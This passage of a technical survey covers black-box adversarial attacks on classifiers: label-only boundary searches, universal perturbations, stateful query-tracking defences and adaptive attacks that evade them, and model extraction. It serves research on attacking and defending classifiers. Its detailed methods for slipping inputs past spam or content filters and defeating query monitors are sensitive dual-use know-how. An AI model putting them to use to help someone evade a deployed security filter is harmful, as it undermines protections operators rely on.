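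If the classifier adds noise that changes labels near the boundary, a binary search can fail, because one misleading label sends the attacker into the wrong half of the range. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with randomized outputs, so attackers can overcome this kind of noise.

### Attacks with a few hundred queries

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tentatively claims to be the first study of label-only image attacks limited to fewer than 1,000 queries. Later attacks made such low query counts common, mainly by searching fewer directions.

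RayS, also from 2020, tries only perturbations that move every number in the image up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker starts with all plus signs, reverses the signs in one half of the list, and keeps the change if the boundary gets closer. The attacker then repeats this with the other half, with quarters, and with ever smaller blocks. This works well on images because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients.

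RayS measures each distance by binary search, which takes about ten queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions without measuring either distance. The attacker tries both directions at the same distance r. If only one gives a wrong label, it is the better direction. If both or neither does, the attacker changes r and tries again.

For the two-number classifier at (3, 2), the L-infinity distance to the boundary is 1 in the direction (−1, −1) and 7 in the direction (1, −1). At r = 2, the first direction leads to (1, 0), which the classifier labels B, and the second leads to (5, 0), which it labels A, so these two queries identify the first direction as the better one.

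If a share *a* of directions reach the boundary within distance r, two independent directions give different results with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). This is largest when *a* is one half, so the best r is the median distance to the boundary. Each pair of directions then gives different results half of the time, so a comparison takes two pairs on average, or four queries. In tests, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

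Wang and colleagues compared the attacks on six undefended ImageNet classifiers, limiting perturbations to an L-infinity norm of about 13 brightness levels and attacks to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the range over the six models. ADBA-md is the version that uses the median.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 9% to 25% | 1,473 to 3,374 |
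| Sign-OPT | 18% to 43% | 2,253 to 3,944 |
| HopSkipJump | 13% to 30% | 589 to 1,891 |
| RayS | 99% to 100% | 470 to 1,244 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% to 100% | 198 to 686 |

The test favours RayS and ADBA, which were built for L-infinity budgets. Even so, the last row changes how label-only attacks compare with score-based ones. In ImageNet tests by Dashtbani and colleagues with the same budget and limit, two score-based attacks, Square Attack and NES, averaged 74 and 1,406 queries. The models were not all the same, but ADBA needs roughly three to nine times as many queries as Square Attack and fewer than NES.

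With a perturbation budget of 13 levels, attackers who ignore scores no longer need thousands of queries against undefended models, contrary to what designers of score-altering defences have argued. Withholding scores still multiplies the number of queries the best attack needs, and the difference may be larger at smaller budgets, since 13 levels is a large one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, designed an attack that uses fewer than 100 queries. They choose a starting direction from the pattern of fine and coarse detail in the image, which requires no queries, whereas other attackers choose one blindly and use queries to improve it. When they reverse signs, they keep connected parts of the pattern together, because a block that mixes pixels with opposite gradients partly cancels its own effect. They report higher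 success rates than earlier label-only attacks when queries are limited, on commercial services as well as on ordinary and adversarially trained models.

Liu and colleagues explain that reversing signs works because, with enough queries, the search approaches the signs of the true gradient, which an attacker with full access to the model would use for a one-step attack. They also cite findings that getting only the most important 20% to 30% of the signs right is enough to succeed more than 70% of the time.

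An attacker with a substitute model can save more queries by using that model's gradients to choose search directions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds this guidance to an accelerated version of the distance search. Hiding the scores does not prevent an attacker from combining a substitute model with the distance search.

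A label-only attack is harder when the attacker wants a specific wrong label rather than any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues' targeted attacks needed about 141,000 queries to reach an average L2 perturbation size of 0.237, while their untargeted attacks needed about 134,000 to reach 0.145. *GuidedRay* treats finding a good direction towards the chosen class as a separate problem.

### Tables and text

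Many commercial classifiers work on tables of data, such as credit applications, where some entries are categories and can't change gradually. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, adapted the boundary search to them:

1. The attacker ranks the features by how much they influence the prediction, using a method called SHAP.
2. The attacker makes larger and larger permitted changes, mostly to influential features, until the label changes.
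3. The attacker uses binary search to approach the boundary.
4. The attacker moves one feature at a time back towards its original value, keeping each change if the label stays wrong.

The tests covered eight models on five public datasets, including credit approvals and forest types. Within ten iterations, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label more than 95% of the time in every case and 100% of the time in most.

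These figures don't include the number of queries. One iteration can take several queries, and the last step alone can take a number of queries proportional to the number of features. SHAP also needs the model's responses to different inputs, and Kazoom and colleagues don't count the queries required to get them. Some of the targets were also easy. Before the attack, RoBERTa, a language model, was right only 30% of the time on the Titanic dataset, where the only possible answers are that a passenger survived or died. The results for well-trained models such as XGBoost are better evidence that hiding scores doesn't protect classifiers of this kind from an attacker who knows which features matter.

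To attack a text classifier, the attacker replaces words with synonyms instead of adjusting numbers. According to *LBA* (2026), both an early label-only method that bred and selected altered texts and later methods that estimated gradients needed many queries. *LBA* instead samples combinations of replacements, to work within a small query budget.

### One perturbation for every image

All of these attacks start again for each new input. Hogan and Kailkhura (2018), in *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations*, used only labels to search for a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that changes the label of almost any image. Researchers had already found universal perturbations for models whose weights they knew. Hogan and Kailkhura argued that concealment might still look like a workable defence if every image needed a huge number of queries. A universal perturbation would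 remove that obstacle, and they concluded that they had broken security through obscurity.

They extended the distance function of Cheng and colleagues from one image to many. For a direction θ and a share p, they define

h(θ, p) = the smallest λ > 0 for which adding λθ/‖θ‖ changes the label of at least a share p of natural images.

The attacker can't test all natural images, so Hogan and Kailkhura take a sample of N images and first define ĥ(θ) as the smallest distance at which all N labels change. They measure it as follows:

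1. The attacker starts from the distance found in the previous round and adds that much of the direction θ to every image.
2. If any image keeps its label, the attacker increases the distance by 1% at a time until all the labels change. If all have already changed, the attacker reduces it by 1% at a time until at least one changes back.
3. The attacker uses binary search between the last two distances.

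To improve the direction, they use the same random gradient-free method as Cheng and colleagues, with ĥ in place of g.

Requiring every label to change made ĥ hard to minimise, since its value depends on the image whose label takes the greatest distance to change. Hogan and Kailkhura therefore used two variants. NormAttack measures the distance for each image separately and minimises a norm of the list of distances, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. ProbAttack minimises the distance at which at least a chosen share of the N labels change.

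For example, the two-number classifier gives (3, 2) a score of 7 and (4, 3) a score of 14. These points are 1.4 and 2.8 from the boundary in the direction (−3, −4). So ĥ is 2.8, ProbAttack with a share of one half uses 1.4, and NormAttack with the sum of squares uses √(1.4² + 2.8²), or about 3.13.

No single perturbation can change every label once the inputs include (0, 0), which has label B. A fixed perturbation changes all the scores by the same amount, so it can turn A into B or B into A, but not both. Deep networks have curved boundaries and can have many classes, so a universal perturbation can change more labels in them.

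### Did this break concealment?

Hogan and Kailkhura tested their attack on one small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, which classified 82.5% of ordinary images correctly. They report a high success rate on 1,000 random images with small perturbations, and 100% with larger ones.

The caption to their graph instead gives 90% as the best possible result, because the classifier is then in effect guessing among ten classes. A random guess would match the original label 10% of the time. A perturbation strong enough to push every image into one class would also reach 90%, since the images already in that class would keep their label. Neither argument rules out 100%, because a perturbation could also move that class's images elsewhere. The text and the caption give conflicting accounts of what the experiment achieved. Large perturbations matter less anyway, since covering every photograph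 with the same picture would also change most of the labels.

Hogan and Kailkhura don't report how many queries their attack used, the figure an operator most needs. Cheng and colleagues attacked a network with the same layers and accuracy, and needed between 40,941 and 133,662 queries per image. If the universal search took as many steps with a sample of 100 images, it would have needed roughly 4 million to 13 million queries. Hogan and Kailkhura say they were working to reduce the number of queries with help from models whose gradients they could calculate.

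The experiment shows that hiding the weights and scores of a small network with no other defence doesn't stop an attacker who can send unlimited queries. It doesn't show what would happen if the operator limited queries, added noise, or placed an unknown preprocessing step in front of the model, so the claim to have broken obscurity-based defences in general goes too far. The number of queries needed to attack each image, a concern raised in the paper, has become less important since then because ADBA needs only a few hundred.

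### What a universal perturbation costs

An attacker pays for a universal perturbation once and can then add it to new images without any queries. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack*, provide some of the missing numbers. Their attack, DUAttack, uses 500 images and repeats three steps:

1. The attacker chooses a pattern of diagonal stripes at random and makes two new versions of the perturbation, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. Both versions also continue the direction of earlier changes.
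2. The attacker scales both versions to a fixed L2 size.
3. The attacker queries the model on all 500 images with each version and keeps the one that changes more labels.

Wu and colleagues chose stripes because the first layers of image networks respond strongly to them. They don't report query counts, but 1,000 rounds with two versions and 500 images would take up to 1 million queries.

The resulting perturbation fooled VGG16, an image network, on 92% of unseen CIFAR-10 images and 77% of unseen ImageNet images. With only 32 images, and so at most 64,000 queries, the attack still fooled VGG16 on more than half of the ImageNet images. A perturbation computed on VGG16 also fooled ResNet-50 on 43% of ImageNet images, so an attacker might not have to repeat all the queries if the operator changed the model.

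These universal perturbations were much larger than those made for individual images. SimBA, a score-based attack that treats each image separately, fooled VGG16 on 95% of ImageNet images with perturbations less than a third as long. On CIFAR-10, the universal perturbation was almost seven times as long as SimBA's.

Wu and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, hosted on Azure. They fooled it on 83% of images with at most 500,000 queries. A universal perturbation computed on their own substitute model was larger but fooled it on only 56%.

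They also tested four defences on CIFAR-10: two image-smoothing methods, JPEG compression, and training on images with a universal perturbation. Accuracy fell to around 50% at an L2 size of 8 and close to 20% at a size of 16. SimBA had fooled the undefended network on 98% of images at an average size of 1.94, so these results provide little evidence about small perturbations. They do show that the attack can also work against defended networks, which Hogan and Kailkhura's experiment left open.

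Universal perturbations also take fewer queries to find when the classifier returns scores. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, computed them from confidence scores by querying 40,000 different images once or twice each. They reduced the number of values to search by repeating a small tile across the image. The table compares their results on VGG-16 networks for ImageNet with those of Wu and colleagues. The L2 sizes are for pixel values from 0 to 255.

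| Attack | Feedback | Queries | Images fooled | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 500 images | Labels | Up to 1,000,000 | 77.4% | 3,912 |
| Wu and colleagues, 32 images | Labels | Up to 64,000 | More than 50% | Below 4,000 |
| Willmott and colleagues, one query per image | Scores | 40,000 | 67.5% | At most about 4,950 |
| Willmott and colleagues, two queries per image | Scores | 80,000 | 76.9% | At most about 4,950 |

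The label-only attack may have used about 12 times as many queries to fool the same share of images. The comparison is rough because Willmott and colleagues limited the L-infinity size of the perturbation to about 13 levels, and the L2 figures for their attack are the largest values this limit allows.

Whether a universal perturbation saves queries depends on how many images the attacker has. ADBA averaged 198 queries per image on VGG-19, a similar network, also with a limit of 13 levels. At that rate, a universal perturbation that takes 1 million queries saves queries only if it fools the model on more than about 5,000 images, and one that takes 64,000 must fool it on more than about 320. A spammer with thousands of pictures could reach either number, but someone who needs to get a single picture past a filter would do better with ADBA.

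A universal perturbation can be useful even when it takes more queries to find, because the attacker can collect the labels through one service and use the perturbation on another. For example, someone who has only one attempt at a login check could send the queries beforehand to another service that runs the same model. The attempt would still fail on images where the perturbation doesn't fool the model, which were between a quarter and a half of the images in the ImageNet tests.

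An attacker who wants a particular wrong label needs far more queries. Even with access to the classifier's scores, Willmott and colleagues needed 4 million queries on ImageNet to make it give a chosen label to about half of all images. With only one query per image, they needed 40 million queries to reach 21%, which they acknowledge is impractical for a real attack.

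## Whether a service can detect an attack from its queries

Score-based and label-only attacks send a service dozens or thousands of slightly different versions of the same image. Few honest users do that, so an operator can watch for it. A query-tracking defence stores past queries and acts on new ones that are suspiciously similar to them. This is meant to stop attackers from finding the classifier's errors, but it doesn't remove any of them.

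An attacker who sees the scores of the two-number classifier can calculate its gradient from queries at (3, 2), (3.1, 2) and (3, 2.1). A service that refuses every query within 0.5 of an earlier one would answer the first and refuse the other two. The attacker could instead query (4, 2) and (3, 3), each 1 away from (3, 2). The scores there are 10 and 11, up from 7 at (3, 2), so the attacker still finds the gradient, (3, 4). Steps this long still give the exact gradient of a linear classifier, but they make the estimate less accurate on a deep network.

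### The parts of a tracking system

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, divide these defences into common parts:

- The feature extractor turns each query into a short summary, which should barely change when someone alters the image slightly.
- The query store keeps the summaries of past queries.
- The similarity test measures how close a new summary is to the stored ones.
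- The action is the service's response to a match, such as refusing to answer or banning the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first such defence against adversarial examples. Their feature extractor is a neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of images to minimise

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

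where e₁ and e₂ are the summaries of an image and an altered copy, e₃ and e₄ are those of two unrelated images, and m is the distance that should separate unrelated images. The system compares each query with the same account's earlier queries and calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest. If that average is too small, it bans the account. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them in random order.

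Every attack in the first test eventually succeeded, so the measure of the defence was how many accounts the attacker lost. Boundary Attack used an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts per image, and a label-only version of NES used 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Both attacks lost one account for every 51 queries, so the system caught each attack almost as soon as it had the 50 earlier queries it needed.

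### One store per account or one for everyone

Banning accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assumed that each would require something like a phone number or a valid credit card. If an attacker can get accounts easily, each new one starts with no query history.

Attacks also need fewer queries than they used to. When Feng and colleagues tested the same defence on CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed an average of 67 queries and two accounts, and no attack needed more than 21 accounts. About 50 of the 67 queries checked whether the service kept a separate history for each account. The attack itself took about 17, fewer than the defence must receive before it can raise an alarm.

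*Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all users, so changing accounts doesn't help. It makes the comparison fast by using hashes, short codes that a computer can look up in a table:

1. The system rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It slides a window along the rounded values and calculates a hash for each position. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
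3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It refuses the query if more than half of the fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

Blacklight's inventors reported that no attack succeeded against it. They proposed clearing the store once a day, and estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the next clearing after each detection.

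### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed query blinding, an attack on their own defence. To learn the label of an image without sending it, the attacker sends a version that looks different to the tracker but should get the same label. For example, the attacker may rotate the image or change its brightness. The researchers also trained a network to produce versions that differ as much as possible while keeping the same label.

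Brightness changes were the best of the simple methods. With them, NES succeeded on 55% of images and lost an average of 264 accounts per success. The trained network raised the success rate to 76% and reduced the average loss to 97 accounts. When the defence compared raw pixels instead of the 256-number summaries, the same attack lost an average of only 12 accounts.

Blinding did little against Blacklight. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 0% to between 14% and 33%, depending on the dataset, but none of the other five attacks succeeded on more than 1% of images. Square Attack's successes took an average of two queries, so almost any change to these images would have fooled the classifier.

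A slight rotation leaves the image similar enough for the tracker to match, but a large one changes the classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to the perturbation the attacker is testing. Feng and colleagues found that blinded attacks often escaped detection, but their search had no clear direction.

### What a refusal reveals

A blinding attacker guesses how much to change each image, but can learn this from the service's responses. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had noticed that an attacker who is banned learns that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. They calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account, and expected that attacking the secret feature extractor this way would take thousands of accounts.

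Feng and colleagues showed that the attacker needs to learn only how far apart the queries must be. The attacker sends a few variations of an image and counts the refusals, then spreads the variations more widely if there are many refusals or brings them closer together if there are few. This soon gives roughly the smallest spacing that the service accepts. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and replaces any refused query with another random variation. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the service uses.

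They added this method to six attacks. Each attack was allowed 100,000 queries per image and perturbations of about 13 brightness levels or a comparable L2 size. Besides Blacklight and the account-based defence, they tested PIHA, which uses a hash designed for images, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier for industrial equipment. The table gives the highest success rate among the six attacks.

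| Defence | Data | Unmodified attacks | Adaptive attacks | Average queries per adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 100% | 615 |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a rise from almost 0% to almost 100%. That description fits Blacklight best, because IIoT-SDA was already weak against one unmodified attack and the account-based defence failed against unmodified attacks run from several accounts. Adaptive attacks that used only labels also did well, and the best of them succeeded against Blacklight on 98% of CIFAR-10 images and 93% of ImageNet images.

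The unmodified attacks in this test stopped at the first refusal, which partly explains Blacklight's perfect record. When the attacker tried another variation after each refusal, without adjusting the spacing, the label-only attack SurFree succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet images.

Blacklight also added little to the attacker's costs. NES needed about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and 1,540 with Blacklight. At $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase, for a targeted label-only attack on ImageNet, was about $18.

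### Stricter thresholds and honest users

An operator could respond by also refusing queries that resemble earlier ones less closely. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The false alarm rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service that receives a million legitimate images a day would refuse about 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

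Running Blacklight and PIHA together didn't help much either, since the adaptive Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time. The service could return random labels instead of refusals, which would make the spacing harder to measure. However, someone who sent the same unaltered photograph twice might then get a wrong label.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the conflict between catching attackers and sparing honest users mathematically. In their simplest model, the tracker rounds each number in a query to the nearest whole number and flags the query if the result matches an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β. For an input of one number, their limit is

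detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false-alarm rate),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With β = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the tracker can catch at most 68.3% of attack queries. With β = 1, it can catch at most 38.4%. Inputs with more numbers make escape easier, because a query gets through if any one of its numbers rounds differently.

Raising the false-alarm rate to 0.9% lifts the first limit only to 68.6%, so the spacing of the queries matters far more in this model than the operator's tolerance for false alarms. Measurements are better evidence of how much accepting more false alarms improves detection. On large samples of real images, Hooda and colleagues found that both Blacklight and PIHA caught more attack queries only by flagging more legitimate ones, and that this trade-off worsened as the attacker added more noise. But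 more noise also gave the attacker worse gradients.

### Looking at the sequence

Later defences look for patterns across many queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a minimum. An attack gradually builds a large group of linked queries, while most queries from honest users stay alone or in small groups. The system scores each group by adding up the similarities of its links. If an attacker's 300 queries are joined by 299 links with a similarity of 0.2 each, the group scores about 60, while two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.9 score only 0.9. A second network then examines the shape of the highest-scoring groups to remove false alarms.

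On four image datasets, the system wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of honest queries, compared with 0.77% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA. On frames from YouTube videos, which resemble one another, it wrongly flagged 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA. Blacklight would therefore be almost unusable for a customer who used a classifier to label video.

Li and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. Query blinding succeeded 0.29% of the time on average. The spacing attack by Feng and colleagues averaged 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. It did best with Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded on 20% of images. Some of those images took fewer than ten queries, and the system waits until a group has about 15 queries.

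Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at how each query differs from the one before. HopSkipJump, for example, adds random directions u₁, u₂, u₃, ... to the same image. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. If each has length 1, the successive changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂ have length about √2 and a dot product of about −1, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −1/2 and the angle is about 120°. NES queries both sides of the image along each direction, which gives about 135°. The system collects these cosines over up to 256 queries, and a small network recognises the pattern of each attack.

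Changing the spacing of all the queries doesn't change these angles. In tests where the attacker kept varying the size of the noise, the system still detected more than 99% of attack sequences. When the attacker shifted the noise in one direction, detection stayed at 100% until the shift reached 24% of the image's brightness range. With a 30% shift, HopSkipJump succeeded on 62% of images and NES on 10%. A separate filter removes harmless images that an attacker inserts to break up the pattern, and detection stayed above 98% with it. The tests in *Mind the Gap* used attacks that limit the L2 size of the change to the image.

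*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence scores to tell attacks from harmless sets of similar queries. The first stage groups similar queries using a version of Blacklight's hashing that includes secret random rounding. The second stage tracks the confidence in the class of the group's first query. An attack pushes this confidence steadily in one direction, whereas Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern across stills from a security camera. The Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, checks whether successive values are related. The operator can use the confidence scores this way even if users see only labels.

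In a mixed stream of queries, up to 6% of the queries the system flagged were honest on average, compared with up to 42% for Blacklight. These are shares of the flagged queries, so they can't be compared with the 0.04% above, which is a share of the honest queries. In another test, the system flagged none of 300 honest sequences on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, including successive camera stills, while Blacklight flagged about two-thirds.

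There is less evidence on adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues tried the spacing attack only against the first stage, with two attack algorithms and 20 images per dataset. Neither algorithm succeeded within 50,000 queries. But neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in this test either, although Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two algorithms. The attack was evidently weaker here, and the experiment does not show whether an attacker could disguise the drift in confidence.

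### A second round of attacks

In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three defences that had withstood the spacing attack, including Park and colleagues' system, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. An ordinary Square Attack with a budget of about 13 levels fooled the protected CIFAR-10 classifier on more than 99% of images, and the system flagged only 0.7% of the queries. With a budget of about 2.5 levels, the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of images. Square Attack limits the L-infinity size of the perturbation and was not among the six attacks that the system had learned to recognise. Ali and colleagues describe the system's reported false-alarm rate as low, but that is of little use if the detector misses a common attack.

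The second was the system by Li and colleagues. The third, *AdvQDet* (2024), uses a large pretrained image network, trained further so that perturbed copies of an image get similar summaries. It usually detects an attack by the third query, and it answers a suspicious query with the label it gave to the most similar earlier query. The spacing attack failed completely against it because the attacker received almost no useful answers for adjusting the spacing.

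Ali and colleagues designed an attack called DazzlePatch, which perturbs only the centre of the image and surrounds it with the border of a different photograph in every query. The different borders make the queries look unrelated. The attacker restores the original border at the end. The researchers also tried a version of Square Attack that changes 150 or 170 squares at a time, which spreads the queries further apart.

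Each run of an attack started with an empty query store, as if the attacker had waited for the operator to clear it. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet images for which the attack succeeded after one run and after several.

| Defence and attack | One run, 13 levels | 5 or 10 runs, 13 levels | 15 or 22 runs, up to 23 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, many squares | 59.5% | 67.5% | 96.0% |
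| Li and colleagues, DazzlePatch | 34.5% | 54.5% | 87.5% |
| AdvQDet, many squares | 14.0% | 24.5% | 49.0% |
| AdvQDet, DazzlePatch | 21.0% | 39.0% | 75.5% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping, DazzlePatch | 11.0% | 21.5% | 49.0% |

Where a heading gives two numbers of runs, the smaller is for Li and colleagues' system and the larger is for AdvQDet. The last column overstates what an attacker could do within the usual budget, since 23 levels is almost three times the 8 common in other tests. Even so, Li and colleagues clear their store every 24 hours, so an attacker could finish five runs within a week. AdvQDet could keep its records for longer. Its inventors estimate that 100 queries from each of a million users would take up about 95 gigabytes.

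AdvQDet resists attacks, but it also raises frequent false alarms for some honest users. Ali and colleagues measured how often it mistook a traffic sign for an attack because the sign resembled a different sign. At one setting, it did so for 91% of 30 km/h signs and 99.5% of 80 km/h signs. Requiring closer similarity reduced these rates to 32% and 73%. Such a mistake is worse than a refusal, because the system then returns the label of the other sign.

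Cropping each image at random before classification helped because it often removed part of the borrowed border. It also lowered the attack's success rate in a single run from 21% to 11%. When the attacker then used a smaller central patch and up to 5,000 queries instead of 700, the rate rose only to 17%. All these attacks used confidence scores, and Ali and colleagues left a label-only version for later work.

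### Some queries cost more than others

A price per query understates the attacker's risk when the classifier's job is to catch forbidden material. A spammer can upload harmless pictures freely, but every upload that the filter recognises as spam may lead to a ban. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* calls these flagged queries and writes the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

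where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being caught. Here the classifier itself does the flagging, so the cost arises even without a query store.

Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure. When the original class was treated as forbidden on ImageNet, the classifier returned that class for at least half of their queries. The fastest attack tested, RayS, used a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

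An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by approaching the boundary from the permitted side. Suppose class A of the two-number classifier is forbidden, and the attacker wants to know how far to lower x₁ from (3, 2) before the label becomes B. The attacker already knows that lowering it by 4 is enough. A binary search finds the distance to within 4/512, or about 0.0078, in nine queries, four of which return A and are flagged. The attacker could instead start at 4 and reduce the change by 4/512 at a time until the label returns to A. That takes 214 queries, but only the last is flagged. The slower search is better for the attacker if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 68 extra queries, because it uses 205 more queries to avoid three flags.

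Attacks built on this idea reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified RayS needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries, while the modified HopSkipJump needed 350 to 1,400 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can use millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes attacks that take both kinds of query into account. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert an operator.

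Query tracking makes the attack harder. The slow search avoids flags by sending hundreds of nearly identical inputs, a pattern that trackers are designed to detect. Spreading the queries out avoids the tracker but makes it harder to stay on the permitted side of the boundary. Feng and colleagues calculated a cost of a few dollars, but this excludes bans and human investigation, so it is too low for a service that penalises repeated refusals. Such a service needs a very low false-alarm rate to avoid banning honest customers.

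### Attacks that leave nothing to compare

A tracker can't detect a transfer attack that needs no queries, because the attacker does all the searching on a substitute model and the service may see only the final altered image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their tracker with a classifier trained on perturbations from other models. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The tracker still worked with this classifier, and Boundary Attack needed an average of 391 accounts per success.

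An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using widely spaced queries to train a substitute that imitates the classifier only around one image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tried this with 8,192 queries per image. The attack fooled their ordinary classifier on 14% of images and required 82 accounts per attempt, fewer than any of their other attacks.

Some searches for universal perturbations are also hard for a tracker to detect. Willmott and colleagues queried thousands of different images only once or twice each, so a tracker that checks for repeated versions of one image would find few. An attacker who doesn't care which image the classifier gets wrong needs no perturbation. If the classifier is 92% accurate, trying about 13 ordinary photographs should be enough to find an error.

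## Whether the model stays hidden

Query limits, altered scores and trackers only hinder attackers who have to go through the service, so they do little against someone who has the model or a close enough copy. Model extraction means building a copy from a model's answers.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards for a good copy of a model. The copy may do the same task about as accurately as the original, or it may give the same output on every input. An attacker looking for perturbations can often succeed with a copy that meets neither standard.

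### Learning enough to evade a filter

The earliest theory of extraction was about evasion. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spammers who can query a filter but don't know its weights. They asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost, which may require knowing much less than the whole classifier. Lowd and Meek write the cost of sending x as

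a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the input the attacker would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit.

For the two-number classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, suppose the ideal input is (3, 2) and the attacker wants to keep the total change to the two features as small as possible. To reach the boundary, the attacker can lower x₁ alone by about 2.33 or x₂ alone by 1.75. Any mixture requires a total change between those two amounts, so the attacker should change only x₂. If changes to x₂ counted double, it would be better to change only x₁. The attacker therefore has to find which feature to change and by how much, and binary searches on the labels give both. Lowd and Meek found efficient methods for linear classifiers, including ones whose features are either present or absent, like words in an email, and tested them on real spam data.

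Nelson and colleagues later extended the theory to classifiers in which one of the two classes fills a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Their attacker doesn't reconstruct the boundary. Suppose the detected inputs form the convex region, and the size of an attack is the total amount by which it changes the input's numbers. The attacker picks a size c and tries raising and lowering each number by c, one at a time. If one of these inputs gets through, the attacker has an attack of size c. If the classifier catches them all, it must also catch everything between them, so no attack of size c or smaller works.

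On the two-number classifier, changing one number in (3, 2) by 1 gives (4, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 1), which all have label A. With a change of 2, (3, 0) has label B. Eight queries have shown that the smallest successful change is between 1 and 2, and repeatedly halving that range would close in on 1.75. An input of d numbers takes at most 2d queries for each size of change tried. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, which generally don't have convex regions.

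### Solving for the weights

The confidence scores a service returns may directly reveal the weights of a simple model. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in 2016 by attacking commercial prediction services, whose models included logistic regression and decision trees.

Logistic regression turns a linear score s into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees p can calculate s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. If the two-number classifier returned its confidence in class A this way, the inputs (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1) would return confidences of 0.500, 0.574 and 0.599. The scores would then be 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and solving the three equations would give the weights 3 and 4 and the constant −10.

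Rounding the confidences to two decimals would change the solution to about 2.8, 4.1 and −9.7. The copy would no longer be exact, but a perturbation computed from it for (3, 2) would work on the real classifier if the attacker made it 1% longer.

Some services also return an explanation with each answer, such as how strongly each part of the input affected the score. If the explanation is a gradient, it contains one number for every number in the input. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a copy of a digit classifier to 95% accuracy took 10 such queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels.

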